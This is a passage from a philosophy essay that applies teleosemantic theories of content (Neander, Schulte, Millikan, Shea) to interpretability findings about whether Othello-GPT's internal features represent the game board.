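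Hua and colleagues' networks are a better case for Dretske. When two artificial languages shared a few tokens, the networks used much the same board features for both. A single feature then responded to two sets of names for the squares, so the rule connecting tokens to discs became more complicated while the disc stayed the same. But these networks learned both languages from the start. Researchers could test Dretske's reply more closely by training a network on one language, adding a second later, and checking whether the original features begin to respond to the new tokens.

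### Responding to tokens as a means

Karen Neander worked out what a detector represents by asking what it has the function of responding to. A toad's prey detector responds to a small, dark, moving object by responding to the light that reaches the toad's eye, and not the other way round. Neander concluded that the detector represents the object and not the light. The detector doesn't represent food as such, because whether the object is nutritious doesn't affect the detector's response.

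By the same reasoning, the C4 feature responds to something in the game by responding to the tokens. Garg's comparison with a baseline that ignored flips helps to show that the features respond to changes of ownership as well as to who originally placed each disc. This suggests that the C4 feature represents the disc's current owner.

The order of causes is a problem, however. The object in front of the toad causes the light to reach its eye, but the flip on C4 doesn't cause the scribe or the program to record C3. The move to C3 causes both the flip and the token. So, strictly speaking, the feature seems to respond to the players' moves, from which the network computes the disc's colour. On Neander's account, the feature would still represent something beyond the text, but that would be the moves rather than the disc's colour.

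A defender could answer that a toad's detector responds to where an object was when the light left it, yet we still say it represents where the object is now, because the present position depends so closely on the earlier one. The disc's colour depends even more closely on the moves. This is a good answer for a disc that has kept its colour for several turns, since that colour has also affected which moves were possible. It is weaker for a disc that has just flipped and has not yet affected any token. If we relax the requirement to let a feature represent an effect of what it responds to, we also need to explain why the toad's detector still doesn't represent food.

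### Reading the same moves differently

Peter Schulte thinks Neander's account doesn't solve the problem, and he appeals to perceptual constancy instead. When somebody walks away from us, their image on our retinas shrinks, but they don't seem to get smaller, because our visual system corrects for distance. On Schulte's view, states that come from this kind of correction represent the stable property outside and not the changing signal.

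Othello requires something similar. The sequences C5, C4, C3 and D6, C4, C3 end in the same two tokens, but the network has to use the first move to determine who owns C4. It also has to reach the same answer when different sequences lead to the same disc on a square. Both abilities support the view that the feature represents the board rather than a short pattern of tokens.

The rule-based neurons that Singh and colleagues studied suggest that many parts of the network contribute to the correction and sometimes have to correct each other. Together, these parts could still count as a mechanism for constancy, because Schulte's idea depends on what the correction achieves, and vision also combines many imperfect cues.

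Othello-GPT's representation of the board can stay constant even if its activity as a whole varies. Someone might object that it does vary, because when Vafa and colleagues retrained a network on random labels, it was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board. But a network can encode the last few moves alongside a stable board, just as a person can notice that a distant friend takes up less of the view while still seeing the friend as the same height.

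A more serious difficulty is that the visual system's corrections are also a function of the signals it receives, including those about distance. In vision, we can distinguish the object from the output of this function because different scenes can produce the same signals, as in an illusion. In ordinary Othello, a complete list of moves is compatible with only one board. Constancy therefore favours the board over surface cues, but not over the output of the state function.

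### What the later layers need

Ruth Millikan started from how a signal is used instead of what causes it. In Papineau's example of vervet monkeys, the monkey that calls is the signal's producer, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. The call represents the circumstance in which the consumers' response would help them survive.

In Othello-GPT, the earlier layers produce the C4 feature and the later layers consume it by adjusting the probabilities of moves. After the moves C5, C4, C3, the later layers use the feature to raise the probability of B4, which helps if B4 is legal. In other positions, they use it to adjust the probability of B3 or F4 instead. All these responses succeed only if the opponent owns C4, so Millikan's theory favours the view that the feature represents the state of the board rather than the legality of B4.

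Where in the network the edits work matters a great deal for this theory. The feature in the middle layers has a consumer. Hazineh and colleagues could also read the board in the last two layers of their eight-layer network, but editing it there had no effect. If nothing later in the network uses that copy, it has no consumer and so represents nothing on Millikan's view, even though a probe can read it.

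Artiga's objection about frogs can also be raised here. The later layers' adjustments ultimately have to reduce the loss, so one could argue that the C4 feature represents "raising B4 will improve the prediction". Millikan's answer is to look for the condition that explains how the response normally succeeds. Raising B4 improves the prediction because B4 is legal, and B4 is legal partly because of who owns C4. "This will improve the prediction" applies equally to every useful feature, so it can't explain why this feature helps in some positions and a different feature helps in others.

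A similar reply applies to squares that don't matter to the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* found that the network learns features for these squares too, though less robustly. The later layers may have no immediate use for information about who owns C4, but they use it on other turns, so the feature keeps its meaning, just as an alarm call does when no monkey is listening.

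### Explaining success at the task

For Nicholas Shea, what a feature represents depends on which match between the feature and the world explains why the system succeeds. Williams reports that, on Shea's account, frogs' habit of snapping at small black flying things became stable because those things were usually flies or nutritious objects. A frog therefore fails if it catches one that isn't food. Shea's account goes further along the causal chain than Neander's.

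For Othello-GPT, success means giving high probability to the next token. The C4 feature's match with the disc explains part of that success, because the disc helps determine which moves can come next. The edits support this explanation, since altering the encoded disc changes the predictions as the rules require. The evidence that gradient descent directly strengthened features for discs that affected the next legal moves also supports it. Shea's theory, like Millikan's, therefore supports the view that the feature represents the board.

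But the state function explains the same success. If the state function assigns C4 to the opponent, B4 is a possible next token, and this explanation doesn't involve discs. It would also work for a network trained on the imaginary list program, which never had a board. A defender of the board can answer that the explanation is incomplete for networks trained on real games, because it leaves out why this function of the tokens predicts the next one. The function predicts the next move because the program that chose the moves was keeping track of discs.

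This answer implies that identical networks with different histories can represent different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of teleological theories tend to agree that two people who are physically identical from the skin inwards can have mental states that refer to different things.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to theories that base the content of AI systems' states on their causal history. If what a feature represents depended only on its present role inside the network, the network trained on the grid program's text and the one trained on the list program's text would have to represent the same thing. Either both would represent an Othello board, even though one learned from text generated without a board, or neither would.
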